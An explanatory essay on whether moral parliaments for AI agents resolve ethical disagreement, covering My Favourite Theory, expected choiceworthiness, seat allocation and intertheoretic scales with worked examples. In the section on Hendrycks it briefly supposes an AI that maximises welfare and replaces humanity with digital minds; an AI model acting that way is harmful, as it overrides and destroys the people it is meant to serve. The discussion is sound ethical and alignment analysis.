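# Whether moral parliaments for AI agents resolve ethical disagreement or move it into the procedure

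## What a moral parliament is and what it is accused of

A moral parliament is a procedure for choosing an action when an agent is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary assembly, in proportion to how likely the agent thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain, vote or do both, and the agent carries out whatever they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the idea as a way for a person to reason. Others have since proposed it for AI agents, meaning software that chooses and carries out actions with little supervision, so that designers would not have to build in one theory of right and wrong.

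However, someone has to set the parliament's rules, such as which theories get seats, whether a strong objection counts for more than a mild one, how votes turn into a decision and what happens if the bargaining fails. People who disagree about ethics may disagree about these rules for the same reasons, in which case the parliament has moved their dispute into the procedure without resolving it. This objection may be stronger for some parts of the procedure than for others.

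### Acting without knowing which theory is true

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral theory is true, even when you know all the empirical facts. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares it with ordinary doubt, such as not knowing what to wear because it might rain. Someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong likewise does not know what to have for dinner, and might stay unsure after learning everything about how the animal lived and died.

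Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians already argued over this problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Analytic philosophers returned to the question towards the end of the twentieth century. Some of them, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that there is a problem, because they think what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on that person's beliefs about them. The usual reply is that people have to act without knowing which principles are true. A designer who must give an AI agent instructions is in the same position.

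A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1, and the credences in all the theories under consideration add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option, as a number on that theory's own scale. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats a theory t as a function that assigns a number t(a) to each action a, and writes c(t) for the credence in t. A metanormative rule turns these numbers into one choice.

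The simplest such rule is My Favourite Theory, which tells the agent to follow the single theory with the highest credence. The agent need not compare theories with one another, but the result depends on how the theories are counted. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, and 0.1 in egoism, the view that one should serve one's own interests. If the 0.9 is split equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each has 0.09, egoism becomes the favourite, and the rule may require an act that the person is 90 per cent sure is wrong. The rule also ignores how much is at stake. Someone with a credence of 0.49 that a species has moral standing could follow the rule and impose massive harm on its members for a very slight human benefit. Johan Gustafsson, who defended the rule with Olle Torpman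 in 2014, gave it up in 2022 because it can recommend a sequence of acts that is worse in expectation than some alternative on every theory the agent finds at all plausible.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC, uses all the theories. The agent multiplies each theory's number for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a), summed over all theories t.

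This is the standard treatment of empirical risk, applied to ethics. Stakes now count, and it no longer matters whether utilitarianism is counted as one theory or ten. But a theory with very low credence can dominate the result if the stakes it assigns are very high, a fault that philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a theory on which killing any animal, down to the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human being, even if the killing is unintended. If the credence in that theory is only 0.001 and a long drive kills 10,000 insects, the drive counts as much as ten human deaths in the sum.

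The sum also makes sense only if the numbers are in the same units, a problem that arises before any question of fanaticism. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asks what to do about an act that adds 5 units to total happiness but takes 2 units off average happiness, when one is unsure which of the two matters. Even exact credences do not settle how much a unit on one scale is worth on the other. That requires an intertheoretic comparison, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons are possible. Bostrom's example is a mild case because both theories deal in happiness. A theory that forbids killing absolutely may have no scale of degrees.

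A parliament looks attractive by comparison. Ninety utilitarian delegates cast the same ninety votes whether they form one party or ten. The size of a delegation depends only on credence, so a theory that attaches enormous stakes to everything gets no extra seats. A small delegation can still trade concessions on matters it regards as minor for support on matters it regards as grave. Nobody has to state an exchange rate between theories. Newberry and Ord claim all of these advantages, although they say only that the parliament is "arguably" less exposed than MEC to fanaticism and the comparison problem.

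### From a metaphor to a technical report

Newberry and Ord say that Bostrom first suggested the parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. The version he posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 1 January 2009 is a few paragraphs long, and he called it "a kind of metaphor", probably not exactly correct and somewhat under-determined. It already had the main parts: each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over a range of issues and then vote. The delegates believe that an action's chance of adoption equals its share of the votes, but the parliament always takes the action with the most votes. This false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small parties.

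He gave the example of a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would get their way on most things. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence over those and concentrate on what they thought most important. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival. Neither side changes its view, but the minority gets something it would not have got under My Favourite Theory.

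In a comment on the post, Bostrom wrote that the moral parliament was "far from a complete formal model". He wanted to forbid delegates from using blackmail and similar tactics but had not fully worked out which tactics those were, and he had no rule for setting the agenda.

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had taken up the challenge by October 2014, in a thread titled *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. (In a Polymath project, mathematicians work on a problem together through many small public comments.) They asked what properties a good version should have and how the delegates should negotiate. One early commenter described a parliament with only one decision to make, between options A and B. A is slightly better on the slightly more probable theory and vastly worse on the other. Because the delegates have no other votes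 to trade, the parliament chooses A. The commenter found that hard to accept and wanted the strength of the delegates' preferences to count, but this brought back the problem of comparing strength across theories. Another participant observed that a single scale for all the theories looks like "meta-utilitarianism", and that compromise might be possible with a separate scale for each.

Others preferred to replace voting with a standard bargaining formula from game theory. That formula needs a starting point, which is what each theory gets if bargaining fails. People again made several suggestions: a lottery over the theories' favourite options, the worst outcome for each theory, or the conduct of a typical person who is kind to family, gives a little to good causes and does not murder. Although nobody in the thread had set out to argue about ethics at this stage, the last suggestion has moral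 content, because someone must say which conduct counts as typical and why it deserves to be the baseline.

The first formal write-up came seven years later, in a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, Newberry and Ord describe the parliament as a "value-neutral crucible" for compromise and perhaps consensus. In their example, a diner called Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 per cent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too but that of clams hardly at all, 10 per cent that all animal welfare matters, and 20 per cent that eating pork is forbidden. The theory she finds most plausible favours the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, which is few delegates'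 first choice but which none would strongly oppose. They acknowledge that this is a judgement about how the delegates would behave, not a calculation, since the example does not include how strongly each theory ranks the dishes.

The claim of neutrality is in tension with other parts of the same report. Newberry and Ord call the parliament a family of possible solutions and show that its rivals can be members of the family. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party rules alone. MEC is one in which delegates score every option, the highest total wins, and deals and tactical voting are forbidden. Agreeing to "use a moral parliament" therefore rules out neither of the methods it was meant to improve on. At most, the general idea of a parliament is neutral, and an agent cannot act on that idea without choosing a specific version. Newberry and Ord concede much of this. They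 write that political theorists have no accepted model of the best parliament, and that fully specifying the moral one may be roughly equivalent to "solving the problem of ideal governance". They regard that as a challenge to overcome, not a refutation.

### The proposal for AI agents

A person uses the parliament as an aid to reflection, so a vague one may be good enough, but an AI agent needs a rule it can execute. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) discusses an automated moral parliament as one of several measures that might keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. The system would simulate delegates with different values, let them deliberate, negotiate and vote, and then follow the outcome.

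Hendrycks's case for a moral parliament starts with what could go wrong if an AI followed any single theory. An AI that maximised total welfare might conclude that human beings are an inefficient use of resources and replace them with digital minds. One that followed a strict Kantian code, built on duties and respect for rational beings, would not kill people but would not have to care whether they lived well. Hendrycks adds that philosophers have debated these systems for centuries without agreement, and that even agreement would not be enough. If advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its objectives would have carried the racism and sexism of the period, and today's norms probably have serious faults too. An AI with fixed values could perpetuate those faults, as could a regime that gained control of such a system and wrote its own values into it.

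In Hendrycks's example, people give utilitarianism a 40 per cent chance of being correct and Kantianism and virtue ethics 30 per cent each, and the delegates sit in those proportions. The utilitarians would like to replace humanity. The Kantians firmly oppose this but have no particular interest in human welfare. So the two delegations agree that humanity will survive and its wellbeing will be maximised. Hendrycks argues that people would fare much better under this bargain than under either delegation alone. He claims only that the parliament is likely to make catastrophe less probable when combined with other safeguards.

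The example describes a bargain that delegates might strike, but it doesn't specify the voting rule. If the option with the most votes wins and each delegation votes for its own first choice, the 40 utilitarians defeat the two groups of 30 and have little reason to make concessions. If an option needs more than half the votes, the other 60 delegates can block humanity's replacement without offering anything in return. Humanity's survival in the example therefore depends partly on an unstated rule. Researchers have built working systems along these lines, and they had to fill such gaps.

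### Doubt within one agent and disagreement between people

The number of seats a view gets can depend on how many people hold it, as in real parliaments, or on how likely it is to be true, as in Bostrom's imaginary parliament, which represented a single person's doubt. Hendrycks speaks both of stakeholders who hold different values and of delegates whose number depends on how likely a theory is to be true. An AI parliament often has to deal with both doubt and disagreement, since its designers are unsure what is right and the people it affects do not agree.

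A moral parliament can have the same delegates whether it represents uncertainty or disagreement. If a hundred people each have credence 0.6 in one theory and 0.4 in another, they are all uncertain but don't disagree with each other. Their parliament would have the same delegates as one for sixty people who are certain of the first theory and forty who are certain of the second, even though the people in this group disagree and none of them is uncertain.

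Some recent work in AI deliberately merges the two. Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a proxy for the proportions of people who endorse each theory, and they cite earlier AI research that uses the tools of moral uncertainty to combine the values of groups in a society. Their own example is hard to fit to this approach. A small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can reach only one of two rooms. One holds an unconscious patient, and the other holds a stock of insulin on which many lives may depend if a military blockade continues. The robot has little time and a weak processor, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the rule of helping whoever is in immediate danger should take precedence, even if most people prefer utilitarianism. That may well be sensible, but the weight on utilitarianism then measures how well this robot can apply the theory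 in this building, rather than how many people endorse the theory or how strongly anyone believes it is true.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish uncertainty aggregation from social aggregation. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible circumstances and moral outlooks, each weighted by its probability, while social aggregation combines the judgements of different people. They show why the difference matters with the example of someone who thinks nudity is intrinsically wrong and may want their own phone to block such images. A setting based on the average opinion of all users would override that person's authority over a personal matter. No similar problem can arise when a single agent weighs moral theories it is unsure about, because outvoting a theory does it no injustice. A person who is outvoted may have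 been treated unjustly, and may reasonably ask who designed the vote.

### What "relocates" can mean

Baum and Slavkovik also make the charge most sharply. They discuss attempts at AI alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) that try to avoid moral theory by having systems follow the combined preferences of many people. They argue that such a method "merely relocates" the moral problem, often opaquely. Someone still has to choose who has standing, how to elicit and measure people's judgements, and which procedure combines them. Baum and Slavkovik are not writing specifically about moral parliaments, but a parliament's designer has to make closely similar choices about theories, either instead of people or as well as them.

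The charge can amount to any of three claims, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The mildest objection is that the procedure does not show which moral theory is true. This is correct, and advocates of the parliament can accept it. Newberry and Ord ask which option is appropriate given a set of credences, and the vote does not change those credences. Similarly, a person can reasonably take an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. The objection has force only against someone who offers the parliament as a way to discover moral truth.

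A more serious claim is that disputes about the design mirror the original dispute. This is relocation in the strict sense, where a first-order disagreement, one about what is right or good, returns as a disagreement about the procedure. Baum and Slavkovik make a good case that the design choices are moral choices, but relocation also requires the sides to line up. Someone who believes that animals count equally with humans would need to have a reason, because of that belief, to want one voting rule or one scale, and an opponent would need a reason to want another. That may be so for some parts of a parliament, while on others the two might agree. It is also unclear where such disputes stop. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, argues that designers face a regress like the one that arises when people are uncertain about how to handle their uncertainty.

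The claim that matters most in practice is that the recommended actions end up as far apart as before. If they instead end up closer together, the parliament has produced narrowing, even if no one has changed their mind about ethics. Narrowing and relocation are independent. Two camps might disagree bitterly over the voting rule even though every rule under discussion would send some money to both their causes. Or everyone might accept a simple majority vote without bargaining, and two designers whose credences in a theory were 0.51 and 0.49 would still program their agents to do opposite things.

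### A budget for clinics and farm animals

A small numerical example can test these claims. An AI agent has a charitable budget to spend. It has credence 0.6 in T1, a human-centred theory, and 0.4 in T2, under which all sentient animals (those able to feel) count equally. The agent has three options.

| Option | Choiceworthiness on T1 (credence 0.6) | Choiceworthiness on T2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
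| A: human clinics | 100 | 0 |
| B: mixed programme | 65 | 50 |
| C: farm-animal welfare | 0 | 100 |

Each column has its own scale. The 100 for clinics on T1 and the 100 for farm animals on T2 each mark the best available option on that theory, and they do not imply that the two are equally important. The agent may also choose a lottery, such as a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. The credences of 0.6 and 0.4 belong to one agent. If they were shares of a population instead, the table would be the same, but the 0.4 would represent people who could object to the result.

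My Favourite Theory selects A, because T1 has the higher credence and A scores highest on T1. The whole budget therefore goes to human clinics, the worst of the three options according to a theory that the agent thinks has a 40 per cent chance of being true. Not all other metanormative rules select A, though they use the same six scores and two credences.

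## Who gets seats, and how many

The charity example starts with two theories and a credence in each. Newberry and Ord also take the agent's credences as given, so that the parliament "manifests mid-session" whenever there is a decision to make. This works for a person who wants to act sensibly on beliefs they already hold. But an AI agent has no credences in moral theories until someone supplies them or builds a process that produces them. So before any delegate votes, someone has to choose the theories, decide when two of them count as one, and set the number of seats for each.

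### Which theories get in

Leaving a theory out amounts to giving it a credence of zero, but no designer can include every theory. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a moral parliament tool for donors. It included views that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, might be unsure about. That list is sensible for those users, but a designer working for other people might drop some views and add others.

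Hardly anyone would object if a designer refused seats to a theory of racial supremacy, but only because people are confident that the theory is false, which is itself a moral judgement. The designer could instead admit every theory and give bad ones very few seats. In a parliament of 100, a theory with a credence of 0.001 would be due only a tenth of a seat, though Newberry and Ord note that one can enlarge the parliament until every share is a whole number. The designer still has to decide that the credence is 0.001 rather than 0.1.

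### When two theories count as one

Suppose the agent divides T1, the human-centred theory, into two versions, one based on people's happiness and the other on the satisfaction of their preferences. Both give the three options the same scores as T1 did, and the agent splits its credence of 0.6 evenly between them. T2 now has the highest credence, at 0.4 against 0.3 for each version of T1, so My Favourite Theory switches from human clinics (A) to farm-animal welfare (C), even though the agent has learned nothing new about clinics or animals. Philosophers call this the individuation problem, and it is also why egoism beat ten versions of utilitarianism.

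Rules that add up credences avoid the problem. Under MEC, for example, option A scores 60 with or without the split. The Nash bargaining solution, which uses credences as exponents, is also unaffected by the split. A parliament is unaffected only if the versions have the same views on the choice at hand. If 30 delegates preferred city clinics and 30 preferred rural ones, and everyone voted for their first choice, the 40 votes for farm animals would be the largest block.

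In their 2014 defence of My Favourite Theory, Gustafsson and Torpman answered that two theories count as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain it will never face a situation in which they would prescribe different things. This principle is very demanding, though not arbitrary. An AI agent that runs in many copies and makes decisions for years could hardly be certain that two versions of T1 would always agree, so it would have to treat them as separate theories.

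MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object that the principle of following one's favourite theory leaves any real person with only a tiny credence in that theory. In their example, Tracy is choosing between a larger total benefit shared unequally and a slightly smaller one shared equally. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Because she does not know exactly how much more, the 98 per cent divides into 98 versions at 1 per cent each. They all favour the equal distribution here and disagree only in rare cases. Because those cases might arise, the versions count as 98 separate theories under the principle. Utilitarianism then has the largest single share of her credence, so Tracy must follow it although she is 98 per cent sure it is wrong.

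Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection must rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that policy can lead a person through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off by their own standards. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson adds that a theory with an arbitrary element, such as the exact extra weight it gives the worse off, may deserve the low credence that each of its versions gets.

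The reply shows that My Favourite Theory could survive if someone found the right way to group theories, but it doesn't supply one. Christian Tarsney proposed a candidate in 2017, which Gustafsson quotes. Under it, the agent combines theories as far as their content allows comparison, then follows the most plausible group. Tracy's 98 versions would then count as one group. But T1 and T2 might too, since both could be measuring welfare and differing only over whose welfare counts. The agent would then add up their scores, as MEC does, and would no longer be following a single theory.

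Adding up credences also solves the problem only if the designer has credences before listing the theories. A designer with no idea how to weigh the theories may list them and give each the same number of seats, as Rethink Priorities does in one of its demonstrations. The weights then depend on the list. The table below applies MEC to the charity budget with equal seats for each listed theory.

| Theories on the list | Total weight of T1 | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
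|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | 1/2 | 50 | 57.5 | 50 | B |
| Two versions of T1, one of T2 | 2/3 | 66.7 | 60 | 33.3 | A |
| One version of T1, two of T2 | 1/3 | 33.3 | 55 | 66.7 | C |

Anyone who wants more money for animals would do well to discover a second version of T2.

### Evidence or compromise

To set the weights properly, a designer needs to know what a seat represents. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) distinguishes moral, compromise and epistemic solutions for a hypothetical "AI Decider", a system that makes decisions for people who disagree about ethics.

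In a moral solution, the system applies a theory or principle regardless of what the people affected think. The designer might choose the theory she believes, look for principles that everyone accepts, such as human rights, or ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. In a compromise solution, the system feeds people's actual views into a fair procedure such as a vote. In an epistemic solution, the system treats those views as evidence about what is right.

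Most disagreements clearly call for either finding the truth or compromising. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a system that knows it is closed can ignore Alice's opinion. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, so they need a compromise. But suppose Emma thinks she and Fred are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they are not. Robinson assumes there is a truth about this, so their opinions might be evidence of it. Both also have to live with the decision, which is a reason to look for something both can accept.

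A moral parliament can be a way to handle doubt about which moral view is right, or a compromise between people who disagree. A designer who treats seats as the probability that each view is right may give extra weight to well-informed people and none to a view that rests on a known mistake. If seats instead represent people's claims to a say, the same adjustment looks like taking away votes.

Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, because they either impose a disputed theory or give no guidance where people disagree. She does not think either compromise or epistemic solutions are better in general. Either might produce acceptable and reasonably safe decisions, and either might come close to the moral truth. She proposes choosing whichever approach carries the least moral risk, meaning how likely it is to be morally wrong and how much would be lost if it were.

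This is good advice but hard to follow without weights. As Robinson acknowledges, the less likely someone thinks it is that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, the more risk they will see in building that theory in. The designer therefore needs credences in the theories to estimate the risk, but those credences are what the designer was trying to obtain.

### Whose credences

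Robinson assumes, for simplicity, that we know who the decision affects and that they all get equal weight. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum (not the Baum of Baum and Slavkovik) argues that these questions are among the hardest. He says an AI that follows society's ethical views needs answers about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Different answers produce different results, so society has no single view for the AI to discover. Designers can't leave the questions to the AI either, because any process that could answer them already needs an electorate and a way of counting. Baum compares this with women's suffrage, which men had to vote for.

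Who has standing directly affects the charity budget. If the weights for T1 and T2 come from a survey of human beings, animals have no say in whether they matter. Baum discusses robots that manage livestock, which could perpetuate the cruelty of factory farming if they learned their values only from people. If they also learned from the animals, they might find kinder methods, or even conclude that the animals should go free. Since animals cannot answer surveys, a person would probably have to speak for them, and would presumably favour T2. That gives believers in T2 a reason to want representatives for animals and believers in T1 a reason to refuse. This is relocation in the strict sense, since the people who disagreed about the budget now disagree about the electorate, on the same sides and for the same reason.

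Children, future generations and AIs raise similar difficulties. About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive, and anyone can copy an AI until its copies outnumber both. Baum points out that whether future people count may matter more than whether the designer uses a vote, because an AI that gives them votes may act much like one that maximises welfare, including theirs.

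Measurement can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value a future benefit than a present one. The annual discount rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future benefit more valuable, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Some of the variation came from the type of benefit, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how researchers measured people's preferences. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks her how people should drive will save energy. It's hard to see why credences in moral theories would be easier to measure.

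Someone then has to combine the answers, and two methods that are not obviously wrong can lead to different choices. If one person has a credence of 0.95 in T1 and another has 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.575, and MEC selects the mixed programme (B). The geometric mean of their odds, 19 to 1 and 1 to 4, is about 2.2 to 1, or a credence of 0.69, and MEC then selects the clinics.

Baum concludes that designers cannot avoid imposing some of their own views, but he makes the important concession that using society's views can reduce how much they impose. A designer who enters 0.6 and 0.4 directly has already chosen the clinics, whereas one who surveys every adult makes a moral choice by leaving out children and animals but may not know what the survey will show.

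### Developers, users, the public, philosophers and the model

A source of weights could deserve trust because it is likely to be right, or because the people affected have authorised it or had a fair say. Current practice may provide neither basis for trust. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three methods: collecting judgements from many people, training a model on human ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree on a question, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the answers are correct or enough political legitimacy to act on them.

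The developer is the simplest source of the weights, and someone at the company will be responsible for the product in any case. But Baum notes that if one person sets the weights alone, only that person has standing. AI developers also tend to be men from certain backgrounds. Robinson thinks a requirement of fair procedure might forbid a designer from installing her own favourite theory. Installing her own credences is milder, since other theories get some seats, but the requirement seems to apply there too.

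Users have the best claim to seats when the decision mainly affects them. Rethink Priorities lets donors fill the parliament themselves, so someone equally confident in Kantianism and common sense might appoint ten delegates for each. Donors may misjudge their own credences, but they are still choosing how to give away their own money. Users' claim is weaker when the decision harms other people. In Baum's example, the passengers in a self-driving car would like it to go faster, while almost everyone else would benefit if it used less energy. He cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the car was programmed, which would be an enormous difference across all the world's cars.

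A survey of the public gives many of the people affected a say, which is a good reason to use one for a compromise, but it is weaker as evidence of which moral views are right. Robinson suggests that if finding the right moral theory resembles finding the right theory of physics, a popular vote would produce a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics. Baum adds that claiming crowds reach better moral views requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. People can also interfere with the result. In 2016 a minority of Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post obscenities, because the bot learned from whoever talked to it most. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns more generally that people could manipulate society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them.

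The case for using moral philosophers' credences is that they are better evidence, because philosophers have spent longer on the arguments. Robinson suggests that asking philosophers about a right to free healthcare may be less risky than inferring people's healthcare preferences from their Amazon purchases, although this compares a good use of one method with a bad use of another. Baum is more sceptical, observing that philosophers tend to follow an intuition wherever it leads. His example is David Benatar, who argues that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Most people would think that Benatar's views got worse as he reflected. Philosophers also have no mandate, so expertise alone does not make their weights a fair compromise.

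Relying on the model's own credences does not avoid choosing among people, because someone must still decide what the model counts as evidence and how it adjusts those credences. Robinson expects an AI's knowledge of ethics to be indirect, because it depends on the people whose views it takes as evidence. Baum cites a proposal that a superintelligent AI could work out better moral theories than any humans have devised. But unless there is independent reason to think that the model is good at ethics, its credences have no more authority than the decisions behind them.

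### Why a credence is a moral opinion

When both theories' scores run from 0 to 100 and the credence in T1 is 0.6, MEC gives the clinics 60 points, the mixed programme 59 and farm animals 40. If the credences are reversed, the scores are 40, 56 and 60, and the money goes to farm animals. So a designer who would rather help people and a designer who would rather help animals can accept the same theories, scores and rule and still build agents that do opposite things. They only need to disagree about which theory is more likely to be true, which is their original disagreement expressed as a number.

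One reply is that credences, unlike loyalties, respond to evidence, so people can share their reasons and move closer together. They may not even have to agree completely, because MEC selects the mixed programme whenever the credence in T1 is between about 0.435 and 0.588. If the two designers each moved a quarter of the way towards the other, to 0.55 and 0.45, both their agents would select it. This works only if a good compromise is available. If the mixed programme scored only 45 on each theory, MEC would never select it, and moving closer would not help unless both designers ended up on the same side of 0.5.

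Sharing evidence may not bring the designers closer. Robinson observes that everyone can agree on what good evidence looks like in a simple factual dispute, but often not in a moral one. Suppose the designers discuss the widespread feeling that a cow's pain is as bad as a person's. One thinks people would have this feeling whether or not T2 was true, so her credence in T1 stays at 0.6. The other thinks the feeling is twice as likely if T2 is true, so his credence in T1 falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Each has reasoned correctly from their own assumptions, but sharing evidence has widened the gap between their credences from 0.2 to 0.35.

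Scientific research would not close the gap either. If biologists showed that fish feel pain, a project to protect fish would score higher on T2, but the finding would not show whether T2 is true.

Robinson suggests that a person might reasonably stay confident when others disagree but want an AI to be uncertain, because the AI has to learn about ethics from people who disagree. Our two designers could then keep their own opinions and agree that neither of their credences should go into the agent. They would still have to choose whose credences to use, which is again the question of standing, and T1 and T2 favour different electorates.

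### Theories that do not fit a seat

Even a theory with a fair number of seats may lose the absolute force of its rules when it enters the parliament. Kira's parliament will probably choose the curry, which suits the theory that bans pork. But that ban is supposed to hold whatever anyone else thinks, and in the parliament it becomes 20 votes against pork, which the other 80 delegates could defeat.

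Representing the ban as a number doesn't help much. Baum considers one person who holds that nobody may pollute excessively and another who holds that nobody may restrict how people drive. An AI that tried to measure these convictions might find two opposing views, both infinitely strong. The designer can limit how strong any view may be, but Baum says this distorts the views of people whose convictions are absolute.

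The charity budget shows how much depends on that limit. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.1 to a third theory, which absolutely forbids using medicines tested on animals. The clinics and the mixed programme both need such medicines. The credences in T1 and T2 shrink to 0.54 and 0.36. If the designer scores the forbidden options at minus infinity under the third theory, the money goes to farm animals, as it would with any credence above zero. If the designer scores them at 0 and farm-animal welfare at 100, the totals are 54 for the clinics, 53.1 for the mixed programme and 46 for farm animals. The agent then funds the clinics, as it would have done without the third theory. A penalty between these two would give the theory some influence, but nothing in the theory determines its size.

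Some theories rank options without saying how far apart they are. MacAskill and Ord accept that expected choiceworthiness is undefined for such theories, and they defend MEC only for theories with comparable numbers. Delegates can still vote on a ranking, but a rule that uses scores requires someone to invent them. If T1 only ranked A above B and B above C, a designer might score the mixed programme at 65 or at 70. MEC selects the clinics at 65 and the mixed programme at anything above about 66.7, so the designer's choice of score would decide the outcome.

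Rethink Priorities had to make such decisions to put a Kantian in its tool. Its Kantian gives full moral weight to humans and none to animals, and cares about justice and equity but not about pleasure or pain. It is also highly risk-averse, to reflect the idea that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that this may not be a good fit. Someone who thinks in terms of duties might ask whether an act is permissible rather than how valuable it is, and might behave differently in a parliament.

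A theory that treats compromise as wrong is even harder to seat. One such theory might hold that it is wrong to agree to the mistreatment of animals in return for any benefit, even a ban on worse mistreatment elsewhere. A delegate for this theory would violate it by bargaining, but may leave the animals worse off by refusing. The designer could put the prohibition outside the parliament, as a limit on what delegates may discuss, but that would give one theory a veto regardless of its credence.

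Defenders of the parliament can answer that the delegates are imaginary, so nobody actually makes a corrupt bargain. They can also answer that the theory is about which acts are right, while the parliament is about what to do when unsure, so the agent can accept the theory's view on the first question without accepting it on the second. This second answer works for a theory that doesn't cover uncertainty, but not for the Jansenists, whose strict view about uncertainty was part of their ethics. An agent that gave them seats in proportion to its credence in their ethics would already have rejected that view. Someone who believes that some things may never be traded away has a similar reason to object before the parliament meets, but a utilitarian, who thinks a large enough gain can justify any loss, does not.

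## Putting theories on a common scale

T1 and T2 are easier to seat than an absolute ban, since each gives every option a number. But MEC adds those numbers together, and so far the charity example has treated one point on T1 as worth one point on T2. Nothing justified that, since each theory has its own scale. To see how much depends on the assumption, multiply all of T2's scores by k, the number of T1 points that one T2 point is worth. The totals become:

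- A (human clinics): 0.6 × 100 = 60
- B (mixed programme): 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 50k = 39 + 20k
- C (farm-animal welfare): 0.4 × 100k = 40k

MEC selects the clinics if k is below 1.05, the mixed programme if it is between 1.05 and 1.95, and farm animals if it is above 1.95. The exchange rate can therefore change the result even when the credences and the two theories stay the same, so a designer who has allocated the seats still has to choose k.

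### Whether there is an exchange rate

Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that different theories' judgements cannot be compared in this way, and Gustafsson and Torpman agreed in 2014. John Broome thinks such comparisons are almost never possible. If they are right, k has no correct value.

The most general argument for this view starts from what the numbers mean. On the usual interpretation, T1's score of 65 for the mixed programme means that T1 ranks the programme level with a lottery that has a 65 per cent chance of funding the clinics and a 35 per cent chance of funding farm animals. T2 ranks the programme level with a fifty-fifty lottery between the same two options. Multiplying every T2 score by ten would not change how T2 ranks any of the options or lotteries. So if a theory's numbers only record these rankings, the size of its unit is arbitrary.

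MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply that this argument would rule out comparisons that seem obvious. Take two versions of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Both value human welfare for the same reasons, so saving a human life is presumably worth the same on each. People also make such comparisons in ordinary speech, as when they say that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. To explain how these comparisons can be true, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a universal scale. On this view, the strength of moral reasons is a single quantity, and theories can disagree about how much of it an option has, just as two people can disagree about the weight of a stone.

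T1 and T2 are close to being such a pair, so comparing them in the obvious way suggests a value for k. Suppose the clinics help only people, the farm-animal programme helps only animals, and the farm-animal programme does n times as much good as the clinics when human and animal welfare count equally. On T1, the clinics are 100 points better than the farm-animal programme. On T2, the benefit to people is still worth 100 points, but the benefit to animals is worth 100n, so the farm-animal programme is better by 100(n − 1) and k is n − 1. MEC then selects the clinics if n is below 2.05, the farm-animal programme if n is above 2.95, and the mixed programme in between. Biologists and economists could help to estimate n. A believer in T1 could accept the calculation, because it only shows how much would be at stake if T2 were true.

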